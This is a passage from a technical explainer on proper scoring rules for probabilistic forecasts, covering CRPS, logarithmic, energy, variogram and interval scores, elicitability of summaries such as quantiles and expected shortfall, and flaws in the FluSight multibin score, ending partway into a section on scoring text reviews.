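where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its CDF.

### Halving or doubling the spread

Suppose the forecaster's belief is a standard normal distribution. Consider an honest report and two dishonest ones that keep the right mean but halve or double the standard deviation. The expected CRPS is easiest to find from the distance form. The difference between a draw from the report and a draw from the belief is normal with variance 1 + σ², which gives

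expected CRPS = √(2(1 + σ²)/π) − σ/√π.

The expected logarithmic penalty is ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + 1/(2σ²).

| Reported standard deviation | CRPS if the outcome is 0 | CRPS if it is 3 | Expected CRPS | Log penalty if the outcome is 0 | Log penalty if it is 3 | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 2.718 | 0.610 | 0.23 | 18.23 | 2.23 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.234 | 2.437 | 0.564 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 1.42 |
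| 2 | 0.467 | 1.989 | 0.656 | 1.61 | 2.74 | 1.74 |

Both rules give an honest forecast the lowest expected penalty, but the CRPS penalizes doubling the spread (underconfidence) more than halving it (overconfidence), while the logarithmic rule does the reverse. Under the CRPS, halving the spread adds 0.046 to the expected penalty and doubling it adds 0.092. Under the logarithmic rule, halving adds 0.81 and doubling adds 0.32.

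The logarithmic figures combine two opposing effects. Halving the spread doubles the height of the curve at its centre, which lowers every penalty by ln 2, or 0.69. But it also puts an outcome 3 units from the mean 6 reported standard deviations away instead of 3, and the penalty grows with the square of that distance. This second effect adds 1.5 on average, so the average penalty rises by 0.81. Doubling the spread raises every penalty by 0.69, while the shorter distances reduce it by only 0.375 on average.

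Under the CRPS, the divergence is the area under the squared gap between two CDFs, so swapping belief and report doesn't change it. Reporting a spread of 2 while believing 1 gives the same divergence as reporting 1 while believing 2. The second case is a stretched version of reporting 0.5 while believing 1, and stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of two doubles the area. Doubling the spread therefore gives exactly twice the divergence of halving it, and this doesn't depend on the bell shape.

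In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) compare forecasts whose spread is too narrow or too wide by the same factor, under many scoring rules. They prove that the CRPS favours the narrower forecast for any distribution and any factor. The quadratic rule for densities always favours the wider one, and the spherical rule gives both the same expected score. The logarithmic rule favours the wider one for normal, exponential and several other common distributions, but the narrower one for the inverse gamma family.

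These differences affect rankings because real forecasts are never exactly right. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored the leading teams in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths in the United States. Switching from the logarithmic rule to the CRPS moved one team from sixth to second and another from fourth to eighth. In these data and in a retail sales competition, teams with relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic rule as under the CRPS.

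The logarithmic rule and the CRPS can also reward different reports if the organiser's form cannot express the forecaster's belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks the temperature is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Under either rule, the best report is the mixture of these two bell curves. If the form accepts only one bell curve, the best standard deviation to report is about 1.46 under the logarithmic rule and 1.15 under the CRPS.

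### Infinite penalties

If a forecaster spreads probability evenly from 10 to 20 degrees and the temperature is 21, the forecast density at 21 is zero. The logarithmic penalty is then infinite, and the forecaster's average penalty stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. The CRPS for the same miss is 4.33 degrees. The logarithmic rule is still proper, because a forecaster who is certain that 21 degrees won't happen doesn't expect to receive the infinite penalty. The organiser has to decide whether one such miss should outweigh all the other forecasts.

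If a forecaster's belief has tails so thick that it has no mean, every report has an infinite expected CRPS, so the truthful report does no better than any other. The standard example is the *Cauchy* distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent standard normal quantities. At a high threshold u, the chance of exceeding u is about 0.32/u, so the expected squared error of an honest report is also about 0.32/u. This shrinks too slowly for the total over all thresholds to be finite. Gneiting and Raftery therefore state that the CRPS is proper for all distributions on the number line but strictly proper only for those with a finite mean.

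The logarithmic rule works well for a Cauchy belief, where an honest report has an expected penalty of 2.53. The threshold method also works with Matheson and Winkler's weights. If the weights add up to 1 and every interval of thresholds has some weight, the penalty never exceeds 1, and the rule is strictly proper for every belief about the quantity, with or without a mean.

### Why separate scores miss correlation

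Scoring each town separately gives the same total to the two forecasters who assigned each town a 50% chance of rain but disagreed about whether the towns would get it together. If the organiser adds the squared errors for the two towns, both forecasters get 0.5 whatever the weather.

The same is true of quantities. Suppose a forecaster believes that the noon temperature in each of two towns is standard normal, in suitable units, and that the two temperatures have a *correlation* of 0.9. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The forecaster could report the distribution they believe for each town but claim that the temperatures are independent. The table gives the expected penalties for this report and the honest one under the sum of two CRPS values and under four rules that score the two temperatures together.

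| Rule | Honest report | Report of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two CRPS values | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Logarithmic rule on the joint density | 2.01 | 2.84 |
| Energy score | 0.827 | 0.863 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| Variogram score (p = 1, one pair) | 0.073 | 0.668 |

The sum of CRPS values is proper because a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by lying, but lying about the correlation between the quantities doesn't worsen it. The logarithmic rule does penalise a false correlation, but it requires a joint density. Weather centres usually issue an *ensemble*, a set of simulated versions of tomorrow's weather, which doesn't provide one.

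### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery extended the CRPS to several quantities by treating a day's values as a point in space. The *energy score* is

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two points, X and X′ are independent draws from the joint report, and y is the observed point. With one quantity it is the CRPS. An organiser can compute it for an ensemble directly from the distances between its members and the outcome.

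The energy score is strictly proper if the expected distance from the origin is finite. Organisers can instead raise every distance to a power β between 0 and 2, and then the expected value of the distance raised to β must be finite. A power of one half therefore works for Cauchy beliefs, whose expected distance is infinite. At β = 2 the score becomes the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, so it depends on the forecast only through its mean.

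*Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) explains the energy score in terms of the CRPS. The joint report implies a distribution for any weighted sum of the two temperatures, such as 0.8 times one plus 0.6 times the other, and the organiser can score that distribution with the CRPS. Averaging these scores over all pairs of weights whose squares add up to 1 gives the energy score, apart from a constant factor. The distributions of these sums together determine the joint distribution, so a false report must get at least one of them wrong.

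This also explains why the energy score changes so little when the correlation is wrong. The report of independence is exactly right for each town alone and nearly right for sums that give most of the weight to one town. It is far off only for sums that weight the towns about equally. In the example, reporting independence raises the expected energy score by 4%, while doubling the spread in both towns, with the right correlation, raises it by 16%.

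*Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that found the same weakness in larger problems. In simulations, Pinson and Tastu (2013) found that the energy score was more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or the dependence, and that it distinguished forecasts less well as the number of quantities grew. Strict propriety guarantees only that a false joint report scores worse in expectation than an honest one, and the difference may be too small to notice in a short record of forecasts.

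An organiser can measure the effect by shuffling the ensemble's values separately at each location, as *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) does for weather stations. This leaves the distribution at every station unchanged but destroys the links between stations, so any change in a score comes from the joint structure alone. In the two-town example, shuffling an honest ensemble would produce the report of independence, which raises the energy score by 4% and the variogram score ninefold.

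*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) proposes that, when a forecast covers a whole path over time, a low CRPS with a high energy score indicates that the forecast is right at each time step but wrong about how the steps depend on each other. This error matters if users need the chance of, say, five hot days in a row, but not if they only want a range for each day. A good energy score doesn't establish that the dependence is right, because the score responds only weakly to errors in dependence.

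### Scores that check only some features

The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* uses only the report's means and its covariance matrix, the table of how much each quantity varies and how each pair varies together. For one quantity with reported mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

For several quantities, the determinant of the covariance matrix replaces σ² in the logarithm, and the squared distance takes the covariances into account. If the reported distribution is normal, this score is twice the logarithmic penalty minus a constant.

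Lindgren shows why the score is proper. If the belief has mean m and standard deviation s, the expected penalty for reporting mean μ and standard deviation σ is ln σ² + (s² + (m − μ)²)/σ², which is smallest when μ = m and σ = s. But the score isn't strictly proper, because it ignores everything else about the distribution. A fair coin toss between −1 and 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the standard normal does, so reporting either distribution gets the same penalty for every outcome.

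The formula needs the division by σ². Statisticians have also used (y − μ)² + σ², the *predictive model choice criterion*, which adds a penalty for uncertainty to a penalty for error. Its expected value is s² + (m − μ)² + σ², so a forecaster does best to report σ = 0, however uncertain they are.

Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the *variogram score* in 2015 to check dependence more directly. For each pair of places i and j, it compares the observed gap between their values with the gap that the forecast implies on average:

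sum over pairs of wᵢⱼ ( E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ )².

The organiser chooses the power p and the weights wᵢⱼ, and may give more weight to places that are close together. In the two-town example with p = 1, the report of independence does so badly under this rule because it implies an average gap of 1.13, while an honest forecaster expects 0.36.

The score is proper because each term is a squared error for an average, and a forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the average they believe. It isn't strictly proper because it depends only on average gaps. A forecaster who adds five degrees to both towns leaves every gap unchanged and gets the same penalty. If p = 1, a forecaster who believes the gap is either 0 or 2 with even odds gets the same penalty by reporting that it is always 1 as by reporting that belief.

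The two scores miss different errors. Suppose the second town's temperature is equally likely to be the same as the first town's or its exact negative. The correlation is then zero, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score is the same for this belief as for independence. A variogram score with p = 1 can distinguish the two, because the average gap between the temperatures is 0.80, compared with 1.13 under independence.

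Pic and colleagues generalise the construction of the variogram score into two principles, transformation and aggregation. In transformation, the organiser applies the same function to the forecast and the observation, then scores the results with a proper scoring rule. The combined rule is always proper, and it is strictly proper if the scoring rule is strictly proper and the function never gives the same result for two different outcomes. In aggregation, the organiser adds proper scores with non-negative weights. The total is proper, and it is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is. The variogram score uses both principles, since it transforms each pair of values into a gap and then adds up squared errors.

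A flood agency could apply the CRPS to the total rainfall over a river basin. This score would be easy to interpret but not strictly proper for the joint forecast, because many patterns of rain have the same total. Adding an energy score would make the combined score strictly proper. Pic and colleagues nevertheless recommend looking at several simple scores separately, because it's hard to tell from a combined score what a forecaster got wrong.

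Transformations also help with what meteorologists call the *double penalty*. Suppose a forecast has a storm of the right size but places it 30 kilometres too far east. Scoring place by place penalizes the forecaster twice, once where the storm was forecast but didn't come and again where it came unforecast. A blurry forecast may score better. If the organiser first averages both the forecast and the observation over a neighbourhood larger than the shift, most of this effect disappears, and the score is still proper.

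### An infinite sum of small penalties

The strictly proper rules so far need either a joint density or some finite average. Schervish and colleagues remove both conditions by going back to yes/no events. For the two towns, their construction has these steps:

1. Make a numbered list of all pairs of fractions, such as (0, 0), (1/2, −3) and so on. The list is infinite, but every pair has a place on it.
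2. For each pair, take the event that the first temperature is at or below the first fraction and the second temperature is at or below the second.
3. Score the forecaster's probability for the n-th event with a strictly proper rule whose penalty never exceeds 1/2ⁿ, such as squared error divided by 2ⁿ.
4. Add up all the penalties. The total can never be more than 1.

The expected total is the sum of the expected penalties for the separate events. Each expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster is honest about that event, so the total is lowest only when the forecaster is honest about all of them. Together the events determine the joint CDF everywhere, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to any value. Their probabilities also depend on the correlation between the temperatures. For example, the chance that both temperatures are at or below 0 is 0.25 if the towns are independent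 and 0.43 if their correlation is 0.9.

Because every penalty is bounded, this works for beliefs without a mean, such as Cauchy distributions, and for beliefs that spread some probability smoothly over ranges and put the rest on single points. The logarithmic rule is unbounded, so it can't supply the penalties. A weakness is that the incentives depend on the order of the list. The thirtieth event can add at most about a billionth to the total, so a forecaster has almost no reason to think carefully about it. An organiser can choose weights that shrink more slowly, but they must still add up to a finite number. Schervish and colleagues use the same sum to study sets of joint distributions.

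The construction assumes that probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that when a sequence of ever smaller events shrinks to a limit, their probabilities converge to the probability of that limit. De Finetti didn't accept this as a requirement. Without it, a CDF can leave part of the belief undetermined. Schervish and colleagues describe a quantity between 0 and 1 whose CDF jumps by 0.1 at one half. The forecaster may give a probability of 0.1 to the exact value one half. But some or all of the 0.1 may instead belong to the values just below one half, however narrow the range considered, without belonging to any particular one of them.

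The infinite sum can't distinguish these beliefs because they have the same CDF. To tell them apart, the organiser uses the first round of answers to locate the jumps, then asks in a second round for the probability that the quantity is strictly below each jump and scores those answers with another strictly proper rule. In the example, an answer of 0.5 means the whole 0.1 is at exactly one half, and an answer of 0.6 means all of it is just below.

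## What if the forecaster reports only part of the distribution?

Most people who forecast tomorrow's temperature give one number, or a range they expect to contain the outcome, rather than a full CDF. Such a report is a *summary* of the belief. A summary is *elicitable* if a strictly proper score can be computed from just the reported summary and the outcome, so that only a truthful report minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty.

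### Means and quantiles

If a forecaster's belief has mean m and variance v, a report of x has an expected squared error of v + (x − m)². This is smallest when x = m, so squared error elicits the mean. It also elicits the probability of rain, because that probability is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

Absolute error elicits the median. Raising the report slightly increases the error if the outcome is lower and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome is higher, so raising it lowers the expected error as long as the forecaster gives higher outcomes more than half of the probability. This is also why absolute error fails for rain. If rain has probability 0.7, the median of the 0-or-1 quantity is 1, so the forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

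Other quantiles need unequal weights on the two sides. The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. If the forecaster reports x and the outcome is y, the *pinball* penalty at level τ is

- τ × (y − x) if y is above x;
- (1 − τ) × (x − y) if y is at or below x.

At level 0.9, raising the report slightly lowers the expected loss at a rate of 0.9 times the probability of a higher outcome and raises it at a rate of 0.1 times the probability of a lower one. These effects balance when the probability of a higher outcome is 0.1, so the best report is the 90% quantile.

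Many other scores elicit the same summaries. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) brings together the known families. For the mean, an organiser can draw the tangent to any strictly convex curve at the report and use the gap between the curve and the tangent at the outcome as the penalty. For a quantile, an organiser can apply any strictly increasing function to both the report and the outcome before computing the pinball penalty.

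### A test that the variance fails

Kent Osband found in his 1985 doctoral thesis that if two beliefs share a value of an elicitable summary, every mixture of them must share it. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham later proved a version of this necessary condition for elicitability. Suppose two forecasters hold different beliefs, but some summary has the same value t for both. Under a strictly proper score for that summary, t is the best report for each of them. A third forecaster thinks the first two are equally likely to be right, so her expected penalty for any report is the average of theirs. The report t is then best for her too, so her belief must also have the value t. The same argument applies if she thinks one of the two is more likely to be right, with a weighted average in place of the simple one.

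The mean passes this test, but the variance doesn't. If one forecaster is certain that a quantity is 0 and another is certain that it is 1, both beliefs have variance 0. Their even mixture is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, which has variance 1/4. A strictly proper score for the variance would make 0 the best report for both forecasters. It would then also make 0 the best report for someone who believes in the coin toss, because that person's expected score for any report is the average of theirs. That person should report 1/4, so no such score exists.

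*Expected shortfall*, which banks use to measure risk, fails in the same way. It is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, but the worst half makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose one trader is certain of making nothing, so the worst half averages 0. Another thinks she will lose 1 with probability 1/4 and gain 1 with probability 3/4, so the worst half is equally losses and gains and also averages 0. In an even mixture of these two beliefs, a loss of 1 has probability 1/8 and an outcome of zero has probability 1/2. The worst half then consists of the losses and some of the zeros, and averages −0.25.

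Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable at any level if the class of possible beliefs is rich enough. He suggested that this might explain why so few researchers had studied how to evaluate shortfall forecasts, despite the measure's popularity in finance.

### Asking for two numbers

The forecaster who is certain of 0 and the one who is certain of 1 have beliefs with the same variance but different means. If the organiser asks for both the mean and the variance, their reports differ and the contradiction disappears.

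An organiser can score a forecast of the mean and variance of y by asking for the mean a of y and the mean b of y², then adding the squared errors, (a − y)² + (b − y²)². The variance is b − a², so the organiser can also ask for the mean and variance and convert them. The Dawid–Sebastiani score elicits the mean and variance too. A simpler formula divides the squared error by the reported variance, but a forecaster can bring this penalty close to zero, whatever the outcome, by reporting an enormous variance. Thorarinsdottir (2021) sets this formula as a puzzle in *Forecast evaluation II*.

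Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with its quantile. Let α be the share of worst cases, q the reported quantile at level α and e the reported shortfall. From q and the outcome y, the organiser computes

Z = q − (q − y)/α if y is below q, and Z = q otherwise.

If q is the true quantile, the mean of Z is the expected shortfall. If q is wrong, the mean of Z is lower. One score from Fissler and Ziegel's family is then

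exp(e) × (e − Z − 1).

For any given q, the expected penalty is lowest when e equals the mean of Z. For any given e, it falls as the mean of Z rises, so the best q is the true quantile. The two traders show why the pair passes Osband's test. Both have a shortfall of 0, but the median is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so their reports differ.

Until then, every known combination of this kind could be converted into summaries that were elicitable separately, as the mean and variance can be, and some researchers had conjectured that no others existed. The result also affected a debate in finance. The quantile, which bankers call *value at risk*, is elicitable alone but doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall does, and an organiser can score it by also asking for the quantile.

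### Counting how many numbers a summary needs

Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, define a summary's *elicitation complexity* as the fewest numbers an organiser must elicit to compute it. The square of the mean fails Osband's test, because certainty of −1 and certainty of 1 both give it the value 1, while their even mixture gives 0. Its complexity is still 1, because the organiser can elicit the mean and square it. The variance has complexity 2.

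Without a restriction, the definition would give every summary complexity 1. A CDF is fixed by its values at all the fractions, and a single real number can encode this infinite list of values. The forecaster could report that number and the organiser could decode the whole distribution from it. To exclude such tricks, Frongillo and Kash count only lists of numbers that are *identifiable*, meaning that some formula in the report and the outcome, with as many components as the report, averages to zero exactly when the report is true. For the mean, the formula is the report minus the outcome.

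A forecaster can report the variance alone if the organiser observes two independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between the outcomes has a mean equal to the variance, so scoring the report against that quantity by squared error elicits the variance. A laboratory can often repeat a measurement to get two such outcomes, but a weather forecaster gets only one outcome for each day.

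### The most likely value and the shortest interval

The *mode* is the most likely outcome, or the peak of the density if the quantity is continuous. It is elicitable when the list of outcomes is finite. If the organiser gives a penalty of 1 when the outcome differs from the one named and 0 otherwise, the forecaster does best to name the most probable outcome. This is essentially the only score that elicits the mode in the finite case.

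For a continuous quantity, the mode passes Osband's test but still isn't elicitable. Suppose a forecaster's density for tomorrow's temperature peaks at 15 degrees. A strictly proper score would give a report of 15 a lower expected penalty than a report of 30. If a billionth of the probability then moves into a spike at 30 degrees, narrow enough to be the highest point of the density, the mode jumps to 30, and a report of 30 should have the lower expected penalty. But if the penalties are bounded, moving so little probability hardly changes the expected penalties, and with a small enough spike, 15 still has the lower one. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits the mode if the belief may have any density.

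An organiser who wants the mode can come close by asking for the interval of a fixed width, such as one degree, that is most likely to contain the outcome. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that this *modal interval* has essentially one strictly proper score, a penalty of 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. As the width shrinks to zero, almost every outcome falls outside every interval, so the score no longer distinguishes between reports. Asking for extra numbers doesn't help either, because *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that neither the mode nor the modal interval can be computed from a short list of identifiable summaries.

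People often want the reverse, the shortest interval that contains the outcome with a fixed probability. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example, which they take from Frongillo and Kash's later work, that rules this out for many classes of beliefs. In terms of a waiting time and an 80% interval, it compares two beliefs:

- The first spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the first hour, and the remaining 20% between hours 2 and 5. The shortest 80% interval is the first hour.
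- The second spreads 80% evenly over the first two hours and treats the rest in the same way. The shortest 80% interval is the first two hours.

Any mixture of these beliefs, however close to the first, gives 80% to the first two hours but less than 80% to the first hour, so its shortest interval is the first two hours. Under a strictly proper score, someone with the first belief expects a strictly lower penalty from reporting one hour than from reporting two. Expected penalties change in proportion to the share of the second belief, so the same must hold for a mixture in which that share is tiny. But a strictly proper score should make the two-hour report the best one for that mixture.

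Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to whole-number quantities and to many classes of continuous beliefs. In 2020 the question was still open for beliefs whose density is positive everywhere, such as mixtures of bell curves.

An organiser who wants an interval can avoid the difficulty by asking for the *equal-tailed* interval, which leaves the same probability above and below it. At 90%, it runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and both are elicitable. If the density is symmetric with a single peak, the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest. If the density falls steadily from a peak at zero, as it often does for waiting times, the shortest interval starts at zero and the equal-tailed one starts above zero.

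### Point forecasts without a named summary

Organisers often ask for a "point forecast" or a "best guess" without saying which summary they want, then score the answers with the usual error measure. To show how this can go wrong, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset's value and compared several forecasters. The first knew how the simulation worked and reported the true mean for each day. The second always reported 5, and the third always 0.05. A fourth, added later, knew both the simulation and the score, and reported the value that minimised the expected penalty.

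| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error divided by outcome | Absolute error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the true mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always reports 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always reports 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Adapts the report to the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The well-informed forecaster loses to at least one of the constant reports under every measure except squared error. In this simulation the median is only 0.455 times the mean, so absolute error favours reports well below the mean. Dividing the error by the outcome favours even lower reports, because many of the simulated values are close to zero. On those days a moderate forecast has a very large percentage error, whereas a forecast close to zero has an error of about 100% every day. Gneiting cites surveys in which between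 9% and 52% of responding businesses and organisations used this percentage error.

*Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2026), the guide to a software package for evaluating forecasts, gives a milder example. Subtracting about 10 from a correct forecast of the mean lowers its average absolute error from 34.5 to 32.5 but raises its squared error from 2,171 to 2,290.

Gneiting recommends one of two remedies. The organiser can announce the score in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best report. Or the organiser can name an elicitable summary, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and use a score that elicits it.

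### Intervals in epidemic forecasting

In 1972 Robert Winkler proposed a score for equal-tailed intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the *interval score* is

- the width u − l;
- plus (2/α) × (l − y) if the outcome y is below l;
- plus (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of extra width. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of two pinball penalties, one for each end. If the outcome is inside the interval, the penalties are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to α/2 times the width. Because each pinball penalty elicits its own quantile, the interval score is strictly proper for the two ends together. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, apart from equivalent versions, it is the only such score that treats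 misses above and below alike and doesn't change when the forecast and the outcome shift by the same amount.

With whole-number outcomes, the interval score can leave the forecaster indifferent between several intervals. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the organiser asks for an 80% interval. The intervals 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 all have an expected score of 3, although their probabilities of containing the outcome range from 0.8 to 1.

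Epidemic forecasters usually submit several intervals and a median, which the *weighted interval score* combines. With K intervals, it is

[½ × |y − median| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score k)] / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ, so each interval contributes the sum of the pinball penalties at its two endpoints. The score is therefore twice the average pinball penalty over the reported quantiles.

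Suppose a forecaster reports a median of 100 hospital admissions for next week, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200. The actual number is 220.

| Level | Reported quantile | Pinball penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.05 × 170 = 8.5 |
| 25% | 80 | 0.25 × 140 = 35 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.5 × 120 = 60 |
| 75% | 130 | 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 |
| 95% | 200 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 |

These add up to 190, and twice their average is 76. The interval formula gives the same result. The 50% interval scores 50 + 4 × 90 = 410, the 90% interval scores 150 + 20 × 20 = 550, and the median misses by 120. The weighted sum is 60 + 102.5 + 27.5 = 190, and dividing it by 2.5 gives 76. Bosse splits such a score by cause. Here the width of the intervals contributes 8 of the 76, and forecasting too low contributes 68.

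A second forecaster has the same median but narrower intervals, 95 to 105 and 85 to 120. If there are 220 admissions, the second forecaster scores 111.7 and the first scores 76. If there are 110, the second scores 5.7 and the first scores 10.

The reported quantiles are the only part of the distribution that affects the score, so a forecaster who reports these five numbers truthfully has no reason to think about how the top 5% of the probability is spread above 200. As the organiser adds more equally spaced quantile levels, the score approaches the CRPS of the full distribution.

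### A contest score that rewarded overconfidence

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a yearly influenza forecasting contest called FluSight. Teams gave probabilities for the week in which the season would peak, and for the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers used a *multibin* logarithmic score. It took the logarithm of the total probability given to the bin that contained the outcome and its neighbours, rather than to that bin alone. The neighbours were the five bins on each side for illness levels and one week on each side for timing. The organisers wanted to give credit to forecasts that were accurate enough for practical purposes.

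*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows how a forecaster could exploit this. In its examples, restated here as penalties, the forecaster believes the season will peak in one of a few weeks.

| Belief | Expected penalty of honest report | Best report | Its expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3, 4 and 5: 1/3 each | 0.270 | Week 4 with certainty | 0 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.637 | Weeks 3 and 5: 1/2 each | 0.462 |
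| Weeks 2 to 6: 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.417 | Week 3: 0.91; week 5: 0.09 | 0.256 |

In the first case, a forecaster who names week 4 with certainty gets full credit in all three weeks that seem possible. In the second, the best report gives no probability to week 4, the week the forecaster thinks is most likely.

The multibin score differs only by a constant from the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is averaged with its neighbours'. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, the forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match the belief, and so must submit something sharper than the belief. The problem arises because the score blurs the forecast but not the outcome. An organiser could instead group the weeks into fixed, non-overlapping blocks for both the forecast and the outcome, and the score would be proper.

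Bracher then modified real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. The modified forecasts had lower average penalties for all seven quantities in the contest. For illness levels one week ahead, the penalty fell from 0.30 to 0.19. Yet the modified forecasts consisted of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official. Bracher doubts that any team cheated, but teams often tune their models to the contest score, which can produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

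The contest also capped the logarithmic penalty at 10 to avoid infinite penalties. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the cap makes even the ordinary logarithmic rule improper. An outcome with a probability below about 0.000045 already receives the maximum penalty, so a forecaster can report zero for it and move the probability to other outcomes without a larger penalty if it occurs. The CDC and the Covid-19 Forecast Hub have since moved to interval scores, according to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022).

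### Forecasts in the form of a few samples

A weather centre that runs ten simulations of tomorrow's temperature submits ten numbers. The organiser can treat them as a distribution that gives each number a probability of 1/10, and compute the CRPS from distances. For M members x₁ to x_M, this is

(average of |xᵢ − y| over all members) − ½ × (average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all M² pairs).

The M² pairs include each member paired with itself, at distance zero. If the members are independent draws from some distribution, the second average is therefore too small, with an expected value of 1 − 1/M times the value for the distribution itself. Because subtracting this term offsets part of the penalty for spread, the ensemble's expected penalty is higher than that of the distribution it was drawn from.

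Suppose the forecaster's belief is a standard normal distribution. An honest report of the full distribution then has an expected CRPS of 0.564. The table shows the expected score of an ensemble drawn from that belief, and of one drawn from a normal distribution with the spread that minimises the expected score.

| Members | Expected score, honest spread of 1 | Best spread | Expected score at best spread |
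|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.38 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.69 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.83 | 0.615 |
| 50 | 0.575 | 0.96 | 0.575 |

A small ensemble thus scores worse than a large one even if both draw from the same distribution, and the small one improves its score by understating its spread. An organiser comparing two weather centres with ensembles of different sizes might conclude that the centre with more computing power has the better model.

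The statistician Christopher Ferro calls a score for ensembles *fair* if its expected value is best when the members are draws from the forecaster's belief. The fair CRPS divides the sum of the distances between pairs by M(M − 1) instead of M², so it doesn't count pairs that match a member with itself. In the example, its expected value for an honest ensemble of two or more members is always 0.564, and the best spread is 1.

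The correction assumes that the members are random draws. A forecaster who can choose any two numbers could submit −1,000 and 1,000. For any temperature in between, their average distance to the outcome is 1,000, which is also half the distance between them, so the fair CRPS is zero. Under the ordinary CRPS, the same forecaster does best by submitting the 25% and 75% quantiles, or, with M numbers, quantiles at evenly spaced levels. The ordinary score therefore suits forecasters who choose their numbers deliberately, and the fair score suits forecasts from simulations.

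### Reports restricted to a family of distributions

When a form accepts only certain distributions and the forecaster's belief isn't among them, the report with the best expected score can depend on which strictly proper score is used. For example, if the forecaster must report a single bell curve, the best curve under the logarithmic rule can differ from the best curve under the CRPS.

Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study this for summaries that the organiser computes from others, such as the variance, which is computed from the mean of y and the mean of y². The total penalty is a weighted sum of one term for each mean. Suppose the forecaster's belief has mean 2 and variance 4, so the mean of y² is 8, but the form accepts only *Poisson* distributions, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals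 the mean. The forecaster then reports a single number θ, which implies a mean of θ, a variance of θ and a mean of y² equal to θ + θ².

| Weight on mean of y | Weight on mean of y² | Best θ, which is also the implied variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.37 |

The true variance is 4, so an organiser who wants the variance does best here to give the mean no weight. Hu and Kash found the same pattern in their simulations. The implied value of the target moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased, and setting one of the weights to zero was often best. They prove that this must happen under certain conditions on the family and the summaries. But the other summaries may then get worse. Here, ignoring the mean leads to a report that overstates it by 0.37.

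### Beliefs written as text

A student who reviews a classmate's proof might write that the induction hypothesis is right but one step is missing. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, score such reviews against the instructor's own review. The simplest method is to ask a language model how well the two texts agree, but this isn't proper, and a student may expect a higher score after inventing comments. Lu and colleagues build on a method that Wu and Hartline proposed in 2024, which turns the text into numbers first:

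1. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews for an assignment and produces a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
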